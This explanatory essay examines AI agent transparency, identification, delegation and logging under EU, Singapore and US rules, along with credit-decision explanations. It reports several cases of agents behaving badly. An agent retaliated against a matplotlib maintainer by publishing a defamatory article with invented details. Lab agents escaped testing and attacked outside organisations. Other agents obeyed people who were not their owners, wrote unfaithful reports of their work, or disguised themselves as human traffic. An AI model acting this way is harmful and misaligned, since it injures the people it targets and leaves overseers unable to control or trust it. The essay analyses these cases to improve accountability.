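The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, delayed them. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write the standards that companies can follow to show compliance, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes a shorter extension for the duty to mark synthetic content. The other transparency duties got no extension, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

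| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 notices, and the Commission's power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by content generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
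| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as lending and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

For a year and four months, a loan applicant in the EU has a right to know that she is chatting with software, but the AI Act does not entitle her to know that software is helping to decide her case. The GDPR partly fills this gap because it already requires organisations to tell people about decisions that fall under Article 22. Applicants lose most from the delay when a human signs their refusal after reading an agent's advice.

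### Article 50 and agents

Under Article 50, developers must make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. Deployers must also label deep fakes, and must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

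The European Commission expects an agent that makes bookings, negotiates or handles correspondence to disclose that it is artificial and also on whose behalf it is acting. Developers often can't tell beforehand whether their agent will deal with people, so they should make it identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

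Knowing whom an agent acts for is probably more useful than knowing that it is software. When an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer maintainer online, he needed to know who was running it. But Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a developer could argue that the Commission has added a duty the legislators left out.

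Article 50 also covers agents' conversations with people better than their decisions about them. The lender's agent writes to the van buyer and reads her replies, so its developer must build in a notice. If the same agent worked in the background and a credit officer wrote to her, she would not be interacting with it, and Article 50 would not require a notice. To try to stop companies from exploiting this, the guidelines exempt a message only if a human has properly reviewed and sent it. The possibility of review is not enough. Even so, an agent that ranks her application without contacting her needs no notice under Article 50, although it may affect her far more than one that asks for a payslip.

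### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, relies on guidance instead of penalties. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers before deploying it, make humans meaningfully accountable, install technical controls, and inform and train users. To make accountability meaningful, a company should decide which of its teams is responsible for what, set approval checkpoints, and check that the approvals work in practice.

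The paper's advice on transparency depends on the user. Customers should know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and how to reach a human. Employees who work with agents also need training to notice the agents' mistakes.

The framework is more useful than Article 50 for identifying who should answer a complaint, since a notice about AI may not tell the customer whom to contact. But the framework is voluntary. An applicant refused a loan in Singapore could complain that the lender broke data protection or contract law, but not that it ignored the framework. The framework may still gain some force if large customers write it into their contracts with suppliers, or if courts treat it as evidence of reasonable care.

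### An undisclosed shopper

Article 50 protects people, but businesses may also want to know when a visitor is an agent. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, began over Amazon's objection that Perplexity's Comet browser, which includes an assistant that can shop for its user, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an assistant works for its user just as a human assistant would. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step.

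Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute. The district court found that Amazon was likely to win and granted a preliminary injunction. On 4 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit vacated it. McCarthy (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that Perplexity's assistant is "a tool, not a person", and that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon through it. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals.

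The ruling doesn't establish that agents may hide what they are. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access", left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for the assistant's actions, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that Amazon might now pursue users instead of Perplexity. Shoppers who use an agent are unlikely to have checked whether the shop allows agents.

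The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the district court. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports Amazon's allegation that what Perplexity told the appeals judges was inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Perplexity's servers do more of the work than the judges believed, the conclusion that only the user accesses Amazon is harder to defend.

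Anti-hacking law is poorly suited to deciding whether AI agents must identify themselves to websites, because it governs access rather than disclosure. A duty to identify agents would address Amazon's complaint more directly. It would also make it easier for Amazon to block rival shopping agents, as it did with Meta's Muse in September, so a legislature would have to decide whether a shop may refuse an agent solely because it is an agent.

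### Patients who are not told

A patient has more at stake than an online shop and is less able to find out what she is dealing with. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) examines diagnostic AI in Tanzania, Zambia and Ghana. It defines an autonomous diagnostic agent as a system that analyses a patient's data without a clinician's input at the time and produces a result for someone to act on, with no compulsory human review before they do. Some of its examples only classify images, so they are simpler than the agents that lenders use, but they still replace a human judgment.

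In Tanzania, clinics screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis with software called CAD4TB, which can work without internet access or a trained reader on site. In an early study there, the software gave a randomly chosen patient with tuberculosis a higher score than one without it 84 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Brown and Yamoah report that patients are not told that software read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask for a human reading. In Ghana, telephone companies and health platforms offer chatbots that assess symptoms, and some users rely mainly on the chatbot's advice to decide whether to see a doctor.

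Brown and Yamoah interviewed no patients and observed no clinics. For Zambia, their evidence is that the validation studies and later documents don't discuss what patients knew. A nurse may have explained the software without anyone recording it. Their case for Tanzania also relies on published descriptions, but it is stronger because the software is meant to work without a human reader.

Under one proposal, clinics would obtain consent that specifically covers the agent, guarantee that a human can override it, and explain results in a form that suits the patient. The override will be the hardest to provide, since the clinics adopted the software because they had no radiologist. A notice could still help in these clinics. A patient who knows that software cleared her, and that it misses some cases, has a reason to come back if she is still coughing in three weeks.

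### What developers publish

Companies that buy agents, and researchers who study them, depend on what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what information was available at the end of 2025 on 30 prominent agents, selected from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with limited supervision, pursue complex goals, use tools to act on its surroundings and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to meet at least one threshold for importance, such as 10,000 internet searches or a developer worth $1 billion, and be a general-purpose product that the public could use without engineering skills.

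Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, and at least one other annotator checked every entry. They used public documents and correspondence with developers, and did not test how the agents behaved. The Index therefore shows how much an outsider can find out about an agent, which is different from how safe it is. Eight of the fields concerned safety, evaluation and social impact:

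| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for building business agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Disclosure varied widely between products. Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had it in one. Only four agents had agent-specific safety documents. Most of the others run on another company's model, and that company's tests are little guide to what happens when someone connects the model to a payment system.

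An empty field doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues use "none found" when they found no public information and "none" when they confirmed that there was nothing to report. A developer might share its results only with customers, or publish them in a language other than English or Mandarin. All the developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments, so a developer's silence doesn't confirm that its entry was right. A filled field can also contain little information. HubSpot, for example, reports that an outside firm tested its agents' security but gives no methods or results.

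The same caution applies to the Index's finding that most agents do not reveal by default that they are AI. The finding is based on 21 of the 30 agents having no documented default, and some of those may identify themselves anyway. At most nine had a documented practice of identifying themselves as AI. Six were designed to resemble ordinary human web traffic, which is better evidence of concealment than missing documentation.

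Companies that sell tools for building agents generally leave it to their customers to tell people about the AI. In the EU, this arrangement has had limited legal effect since August 2026, because Article 50 makes the developer responsible for building the notice into the system, whoever deploys it. The Index predates that change, and repeating it would show whether the law has made a difference. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough. Their figures support this at least for buyers, who can't compare the safety of two products if one developer publishes nothing.

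### Reports to regulators and the research exemption

Regulators can require developers to hand over information they would rather not publish. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, developers of general-purpose models must maintain technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. If a model poses systemic (very large-scale) risks, its developer must also assess and reduce them, evaluate and secure the model, and report serious incidents. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the European Commission has been able to investigate these developers, order corrections and impose fines since 2 August 2026.

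The first test of these powers concerns agents that escaped from experiments. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

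Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape a test, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about the answer. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, so that researchers can study dangerous behaviour without first meeting the rules for finished products. Both incidents happened during tests, so the companies have a plausible defence, particularly if the models were unreleased.

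The Commission has two possible replies. The first is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were live. But that phrase describes trials that a developer plans to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to contain its agent. The second, stronger reply is that developers of models with systemic risks must assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report suggests a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. However, this duty applies to companies with models on the market, and it is unclear how far it extends to their next, unreleased model.

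If the companies are right, the Act's duty to report serious incidents does not cover some of the most serious ones. Regulators would learn about an escape from a laboratory only if the company volunteered it or the victim noticed.

### Whether disclosure duties work

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares selection rates between groups. If a tool advances 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the women's impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so employers can comply even if they publish a bad result, and it relies on candidates, journalists and lawyers to react.

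*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that students checked 391 employers for the disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144 and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some don't use automated hiring tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Each employer judges whether its own software qualifies, so one that says a manager makes the final choice can decide that it has nothing to publish, and outsiders can't tell whether it is right.

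A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that city officials had done little to check whether companies were complying with the law. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to test it, staff misdirected most of the calls. Complaints were a poor basis for enforcing this law anyway, because a candidate who receives no notice doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

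Companies also have a commercial reason not to disclose that customers are talking to a chatbot. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as well as experienced staff. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent, apparently because customers thought it less knowledgeable and less sympathetic. Purchases fell less when it disclosed later in the call, but Article 50 requires the notice by the first interaction at the latest. The effect may well be smaller now that people are used to talking to software, but Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found across 13 experiments that people trusted someone less when that person admitted to using AI.

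Disclosure lets people avoid AI if they want to, and the lost sales show that many of those customers did. It seems to help less with judging what an AI system tells them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments on public policy. Some were told that an AI wrote the text, some that a human expert did, and others saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to the size of that effect.

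A refused applicant differs from both groups because she can't avoid the agent by hanging up and isn't being persuaded of anything. The notice "We used AI to assess your application" would give the van buyer no more reason to suspect an error than the refusal did, unless the notice also included the income figure the agent used.

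## Identifying an agent and recording what it did

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 identified itself as an AI agent on its website, but this did not help him find out who was running it. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent, using the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to the library's code. Shambaugh rejected the change because matplotlib requires a human who understands each contribution, and the project had reserved this task for beginners to learn on.

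The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes how the agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions and the wider internet for material about him. It then published an article that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as facts. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

Nobody had claimed the agent when Shambaugh wrote a sequel to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In it, he gave two possible explanations for the agent's behaviour. A person might have told it to attack him, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the behaviour might have developed from its "soul" document, a text file that defines the agent's personality and can be edited by both the agent and its owner. Shambaugh could not tell which explanation was right, and complained of "zero traceability".

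Six days after the article appeared, the deployer came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the AI Incident Database's copy of Shambaugh's fourth post, includes the statement in which the deployer called the project a social experiment. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the deployer switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything it did. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the deployer usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer denied ordering the article or reading it before publication.

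Shambaugh could not verify any of this. GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, recorded the agent working for 59 hours without a break, which makes it unlikely that a person was typing throughout. But the deployer could have sent an instruction at any point. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the deployer ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. A log of the messages between the deployer and the agent might have settled the question, but Shambaugh had only what the agent did on GitHub. Even the deployer did not know when the line "Don't stand down" was added to the soul document.

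A useful record of the incident would show which agent acted, what software and instructions it was using, on whose authority it acted, what inputs it received, and who approved what it did with them. GitHub's records contain some of the information about the agent and its setup, but almost nothing about its authority, its inputs or who approved its actions.

### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a stable, checkable label that ties an agent's actions to that agent and to whoever runs it. The idea owes much to *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024), which proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as one conversation with a chatbot, so that anyone dealing with that instance could look up information about it. Identifying the model is not enough, because thousands of deployers may use the same model with different instructions.

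In a typical scheme, the company that hosts an agent issues the identifier and records the deployer, the software version and a contact for complaints. The agent attaches the identifier to each request it makes. Anyone can copy an identifier, so the recipient also asks the agent to prove that the identifier belongs to it. The agent uses its private key, a secret number, to digitally sign a message that the recipient has just made up. The recipient checks the signature with a matching public key, which does not reveal the private one.

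MJ Rathbun's GitHub account was a label of this kind, and only someone with access to the account could post under it. But the account did not identify the person who deployed the agent. In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh told Weiss that finding the deployer would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then another to Google, and perhaps more after that.

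### Signed delegation

A shop that receives an order from an agent also needs to know whether the customer gave the agent permission to buy. With signed delegation, the customer signs a statement that names the agent, the task, the limits and an expiry date. The agent shows this statement to the shop, which checks the signature, the date and the limits, and whether the customer has since withdrawn permission.

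Tobin South and colleagues proposed building this on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets people give one app limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the proposal as adding tokens that contain the agent's identifier, its capabilities and details of the delegation.

Delegation becomes harder to check when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose Amina asks her assistant to buy a new laptop for up to £700. The assistant gives the job to a sub-agent run by a price-comparison company, and the sub-agent spends £640 on a refurbished laptop that the shop will not take back.

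| Link | Signed statement | What is in doubt without the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Amina to assistant | Buy one new laptop, up to £700, by Friday | Whether Amina authorised any purchase |
| Assistant to sub-agent | Buy one new laptop for Amina, up to £700, today | Whether the assistant engaged the sub-agent, and on what terms |
| Sub-agent to shop | Order for one refurbished laptop, £640 | Whether the sub-agent placed this order |

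If all three links are signed, the shop can trace the order back through the chain before accepting it. The order must fit the assistant's instruction, which must fit Amina's. A refurbished laptop fits neither instruction, so the shop's software can reject the order.

If only the middle link is unsigned, the shop has a genuine permission from Amina to her assistant and a genuine order from a sub-agent, but nothing connecting the two. The sub-agent may be working for the assistant, or it may have copied Amina's permission from somewhere. A cautious shop would refuse the order. If the shop accepts it and Amina complains, the assistant's company can produce a log showing that it asked for a new laptop, and the comparison company can produce one showing that it was asked for any laptop. Amina can prove what she asked for and the shop can prove what it received, but because each company wrote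 its own log, neither Amina nor the shop can prove which company dropped the word "new".

A signature on that link would settle the dispute, because the assistant's company could not deny sending the instruction and the comparison company could not alter it without invalidating the signature. Signatures help less with vague instructions. Software can easily check "up to £700", but if Amina had asked for "a decent laptop", she and the two companies would still disagree about what "decent" meant, even if every link were signed.

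Signed authority also protects nobody if agents don't check it before taking orders. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers tried to manipulate agents that had email, chat and lasting memories. The agents were often poor at telling their owners from other people. Some obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some accepted a false claim to be the owner. If an agent judges authority from the tone of a conversation, its log can be complete even though it obeyed the wrong person. It is safer for the software around the language model to check the signature before it allows a payment or deletes a file, because that software runs the check whatever anyone says in the conversation.

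### Activity logs

An activity log is a time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, actions and approvals. For the van buyer's refusal, a good log might contain these entries:

| Time | Event | Source or authority |
|---|---|---|
| 21:04:10 | Received photograph of March payslip | Applicant |
| 21:04:12 | Could not read the page; entered income of £0 | Document reader, version 3.2 |
| 21:04:13 | Calculated average monthly income of £1,400 | Income rule, version 7 |
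| 21:04:19 | Received score of 561 | Scoring company |
| 21:04:20 | Score below cut-off of 580; sent refusal | Cut-off set by credit committee; no human approval |

The entry at 21:04:12 contains what the applicant needs to contest the decision. A log that recorded only inputs to the score would contain the £1,400 but not the unreadable page. An investigator can use the last column to trace the refusal to a version of the software and to the committee that chose the cut-off.

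The lender could edit this log after a complaint, so designers often link the entries with hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from data, and changing a single character of the data gives a different hash. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later changes £0 to £2,100, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. The lender could still recalculate every later hash and produce a consistent false log, unless an outsider holds a copy of a hash from before the change. Depositing one hash a day with an auditor would expose changes to earlier days without showing the auditor any applicant's data.

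### How long the law keeps logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, including the lender's agent. Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Articles 19 and 26 require the developer and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law, for example, limits how long an organisation may keep personal data. These duties will not apply to lending until December 2027.

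Six months is short compared with the time people have to complain. In Germany, the ordinary limitation period for civil claims is three years, so a deployer could lawfully delete a log long before a court asked for it. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the records required by financial services law, which may have to be kept longer. The Act has no such additional rule for employers that screen job applicants.

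The Act is also vague about what a log must contain. Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The list includes the identity of the people who verified the results. For loan or hiring decisions, the Act does not expressly require the log to record who approved the decision or what that person looked at. Without those details, the log is weak evidence of whether a human meaningfully reviewed the case.

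### Binding Agent ID

Lin and colleagues designed Binding Agent ID to provide the identifier, the delegation and the log in one system. A signature key shows who holds it but not which program used it, so someone who stole an agent's key could run different software under the agent's name. Their identifier therefore combines the agent's name and its owner's identifier with hashes of the agent's program and configuration. The system stores this identifier on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly.

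When the owner starts the agent, a camera takes a picture of the owner's face and software turns it into a list of 128 numbers, *v*. The system compares *v* with a stored list, *w*, and accepts the owner if

(*v* · *w*) / (|*v*| |*w*|) ≥ τ

The left side measures how closely the lists match and equals 1 when they are identical, and τ is the threshold for a match. The agent then proves that its configuration has the registered hash. After that, it produces a proof for each step of its work, showing that the registered program processed the inputs and that replies from outside services, such as a language model, came from the right servers. Each proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder steps unnoticed. These are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private data.

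Lin and colleagues measured a prototype on a computer with an Apple M1 chip:

| Stage | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's face | 15.0 seconds | 14 milliseconds |
| Configuration | 31.4 seconds | 28 milliseconds |
| First step of work | 40.1 seconds | 43 milliseconds |
| Second step | 37.7 seconds | 74 milliseconds |
| Third step | 38.3 seconds | 93 milliseconds |

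A three-step session thus took about 2 minutes 42 seconds to prove. That might be acceptable for a house purchase but not for ordinary browsing. The same computer would have needed nearly eight days to prove the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face break-in, at about 39 seconds a step. Lin and colleagues accept that the system needs to be faster before it can spread beyond specialised, high-security uses.

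If MJ Rathbun's soul document had been part of its registered configuration, the system could have narrowed down when "Don't stand down" appeared, which was one of Shambaugh's questions. Any edit would have changed the hash, and the agent could not have continued under its registered identity until its owner recorded a timestamped update. The timestamps would not have shown whether the deployer or the agent wrote the line.

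The face check compares two lists of numbers, so a person who controlled the device might supply the stored list twice and get a perfect match, unless something else protects the camera. Even a genuine match shows only that the owner was present when the session began, not that the owner read an article the agent published two days later. The proofs also can't detect a bad rule that the agent follows correctly. They would show only that the lender's agent entered a zero for the unreadable payslip, as programmed.

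### The American standards project

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is taking a more conventional approach. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposed a project on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project would apply existing identity practices to agents in businesses, using products already on the market, and turn the results into a practical guide. NIST launched its wider AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

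The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a 10 November conference talk by one of the paper's authors, still describes the demonstration as planned. The eventual guide could help a lender control its own agents and check those of its suppliers. It would do little about an agent like MJ Rathbun, because the deployer ran it as a private experiment and had no security department to use the guide.

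### Finding the step that went wrong

An investigator with the lender's log could find the zero in a minute. Other logs contain thousands of entries from several agents, and each agent may have acted sensibly on the previous agent's output.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the agent and step responsible for a failed task. They collected logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the decisive error in each log, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5 per cent of the time, but the best for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2 per cent of the time.

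*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by having the model guess the hidden cause of a failure, propose the smallest correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. The method found the right step in 47.5 per cent of logs from automatically assembled teams of agents, and in 29.3 per cent of the more complex logs from a hand-designed team. Language models have improved greatly since, so current tools may well do better. At the 2025 rates, the model's answer could help an investigator decide where to start reading, but it was not reliable enough for a court to treat as a finding.

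Even a perfect answer would identify only a cause, and the party at fault may not appear in the log. In the loan case, the decisive error is the zero. An engineer made zero the default for unreadable pages months earlier, and a manager approved the agent without testing it on a blurred photograph. The log would record neither decision, so an investigator would also need design notes, test results and approvals, with dates that connect them to the version of the software that handled the application.

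Which error counts as decisive also depends on what the agent should have done. If the lender's policy was to ask for another photograph, the agent broke it at 21:04:12. If the policy was to count missing income as zero, the agent followed it and the mistake is in the policy.

A full log of MJ Rathbun's work could have shown whether the deployer ordered the attack. Shambaugh thinks this matters little to everyone else, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous either way. But it greatly affects what the deployer is to blame for, since ordering the article would have been deliberate harassment. If the deployer's account is true, they were careless to let an agent with combative instructions publish without review and to keep it running for six days after the article appeared. By that account, their only correction was to tell it "you should act more professional".

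### Surveillance, secrecy and missing records

A complete log of a personal assistant's work would include its user's messages, purchases and worries about her health. A permanent identifier would also let shops combine their records of her, much as advertisers do with tracking cookies. To reduce these risks, the assistant can use a different identifier with each shop, so that only the issuer can link them, and the user can keep the log herself while an outsider holds only its hashes. Lin and colleagues' design checks that a real person has registered an agent without publishing that person's name, but it uses a face scan, which is harder to justify for an assistant that books restaurants.

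Somebody must still be able to reveal the deployer's name when there is good reason, or the victim of an agent is no better off than Shambaugh was. He found clues to the deployer's location and background but did not publish them, because he did not want a witch hunt. His concern is a good reason for the issuer to hold the name and disclose it only under a court order. If every deployer's name were public, anyone angry about the article could have gone after the person directly.

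Companies worry that logs will expose their methods to competitors. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a lender ran its registered program without revealing the program, but it would not show whether the program's decision rule was sensible. Someone has to see the rule to judge it. A regulator or a court's expert could inspect it in confidence, so competitors would not learn the trade secret.

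Logs can also be false or incomplete, particularly if the agent writes them. Yang and colleagues often found unfaithful claims in agents' work reports. The software that carries out each action should log it instead, as it happens. These logs would still miss instructions that arrive by another route, such as an edit to an unmonitored file. Copies held by different parties are the best protection, because a deployer would have to falsify all of them consistently. In the matplotlib case, GitHub had the published text and the model companies may each have had part of the agent's reasoning, but that evidence was scattered because the deployer kept switching models.

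Open-source agents are the most serious difficulty for any identification system. OpenClaw is free software that people have already copied to hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and it can run on downloaded models. As Shambaugh points out, no central company can shut such agents down or impose rules on them. A law requiring every agent to have an identifier would mostly affect deployers who were willing to be found.

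The organisations that agents deal with have more power to require identification. A shop or a bank can refuse an agent that has no signed authority, and GitHub could require anyone who runs an agent there to provide a verified name in confidence. An agent could avoid this by posing as a human, so GitHub might end up checking everyone, and people with good reasons to contribute anonymously could no longer do so. Identification therefore works best when an agent needs something valuable from the other party, such as money, goods or access to a widely used library. MJ Rathbun needed a maintainer's approval to change matplotlib, but it could have published its article through any web host that did not ask who was responsible.

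## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The lender's log may satisfy an engineer, but the van buyer will want an answer in plain words. When she asks "Why did you refuse me?", she may want to know what made the software produce the refusal (a causal explanation), why the refusal was right under the lender's rules (a justification), or what she could change to get a different result (advice). The lender can answer any one of these truthfully and still leave her badly misinformed about the others.

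### One refusal, three answers

Suppose the scoring company uses a simple table of points, with these invented figures for the van buyer:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting points | 571 |
| Average monthly income of £1,400 (1 point for every £20) | +70 |
| Credit card debt of £2,000 (minus 1 point for every £40) | −50 |
| One missed phone bill | −30 |
| Score | 561 |

The causal explanation is that the agent could not read one payslip and counted that month's income as zero. This lowered her average income from £2,100 to £1,400 and her points for income from 105 to 70. With the correct income, she would have scored 596, above the cut-off of 580.

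To justify the refusal, the lender might write that it refuses everyone with a score below 580 because one in eight of them fails to repay, and its interest rate covers losses of only one in fifteen. That justifies the cut-off but not the refusal of this applicant, because her true score is above 580.

A reason can also justify a decision without having caused it. Three weeks after an agent refuses an applicant a loan, the lender might discover that she left another loan off her form. The lender's rules may well permit a refusal on that ground, but the lender would be lying if it gave that as the reason, because neither it nor the agent knew about the other loan at the time.

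Advice often takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to change. The van buyer was 19 points short. To work out a counterfactual, the lender finds the smallest change in one item that closes the gap, with every other item held constant. The buyer would have needed £380 more income a month (19 × £20) or £760 less card debt (19 × £40).

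| What would have to differ | Actual figure used | Figure needed | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly income | £1,400 | £1,780 | 580 |
| Credit card debt | £2,000 | £1,240 | 580 |
| Missed phone bills | 1 | 0 | 591 |

All three rows are true, but they are not equally useful. If the lender tells her that she needed an income of £1,780, she will see that something is wrong, since she earns £2,100. If it tells her about the missed bill, she can't go back and pay it on time. If it tells her only about the card, she may spend £760 that she needed for the van to fix a problem she never had. The advice may also go out of date. If the lender raises its cut-off to 600 next month, she could repay the £760 and be refused again unless somebody corrects her income.

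Whoever picks the counterfactual has a lot of influence over what the applicant does next. A lender should at least have to give the applicant the figures it used, so that they can check them before acting on the advice.

### The logic involved

The main European ruling on what an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to provide it. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it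 told her nothing more after losing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's ruling, decided that she had received enough information.

CK then took the city to court. The judge found clear signs that the agency's information was insufficient and wrong. The score it had sent her indicated very good credit, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert thought the agency should disclose the personal data it used, its mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate.

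The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. By that standard, a lender could not satisfy the van buyer by sending her the agent's whole activity log. The CJEU also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. For a credit profile, it suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

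The words "actually applied" may matter most for AI agents, because a merely plausible explanation would not satisfy them. If the assessment sent to the phone company differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

The judges tied the right to its purpose of letting people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. They treated checking the accuracy of the data as a separate matter, covered by the general right to see one's own data. An applicant like the van buyer would need both rights, because the advice about her credit card might pass as an explanation of the logic, but only the data would show the £1,400. Neither right requires the agency to prove that its formula predicts who will repay.

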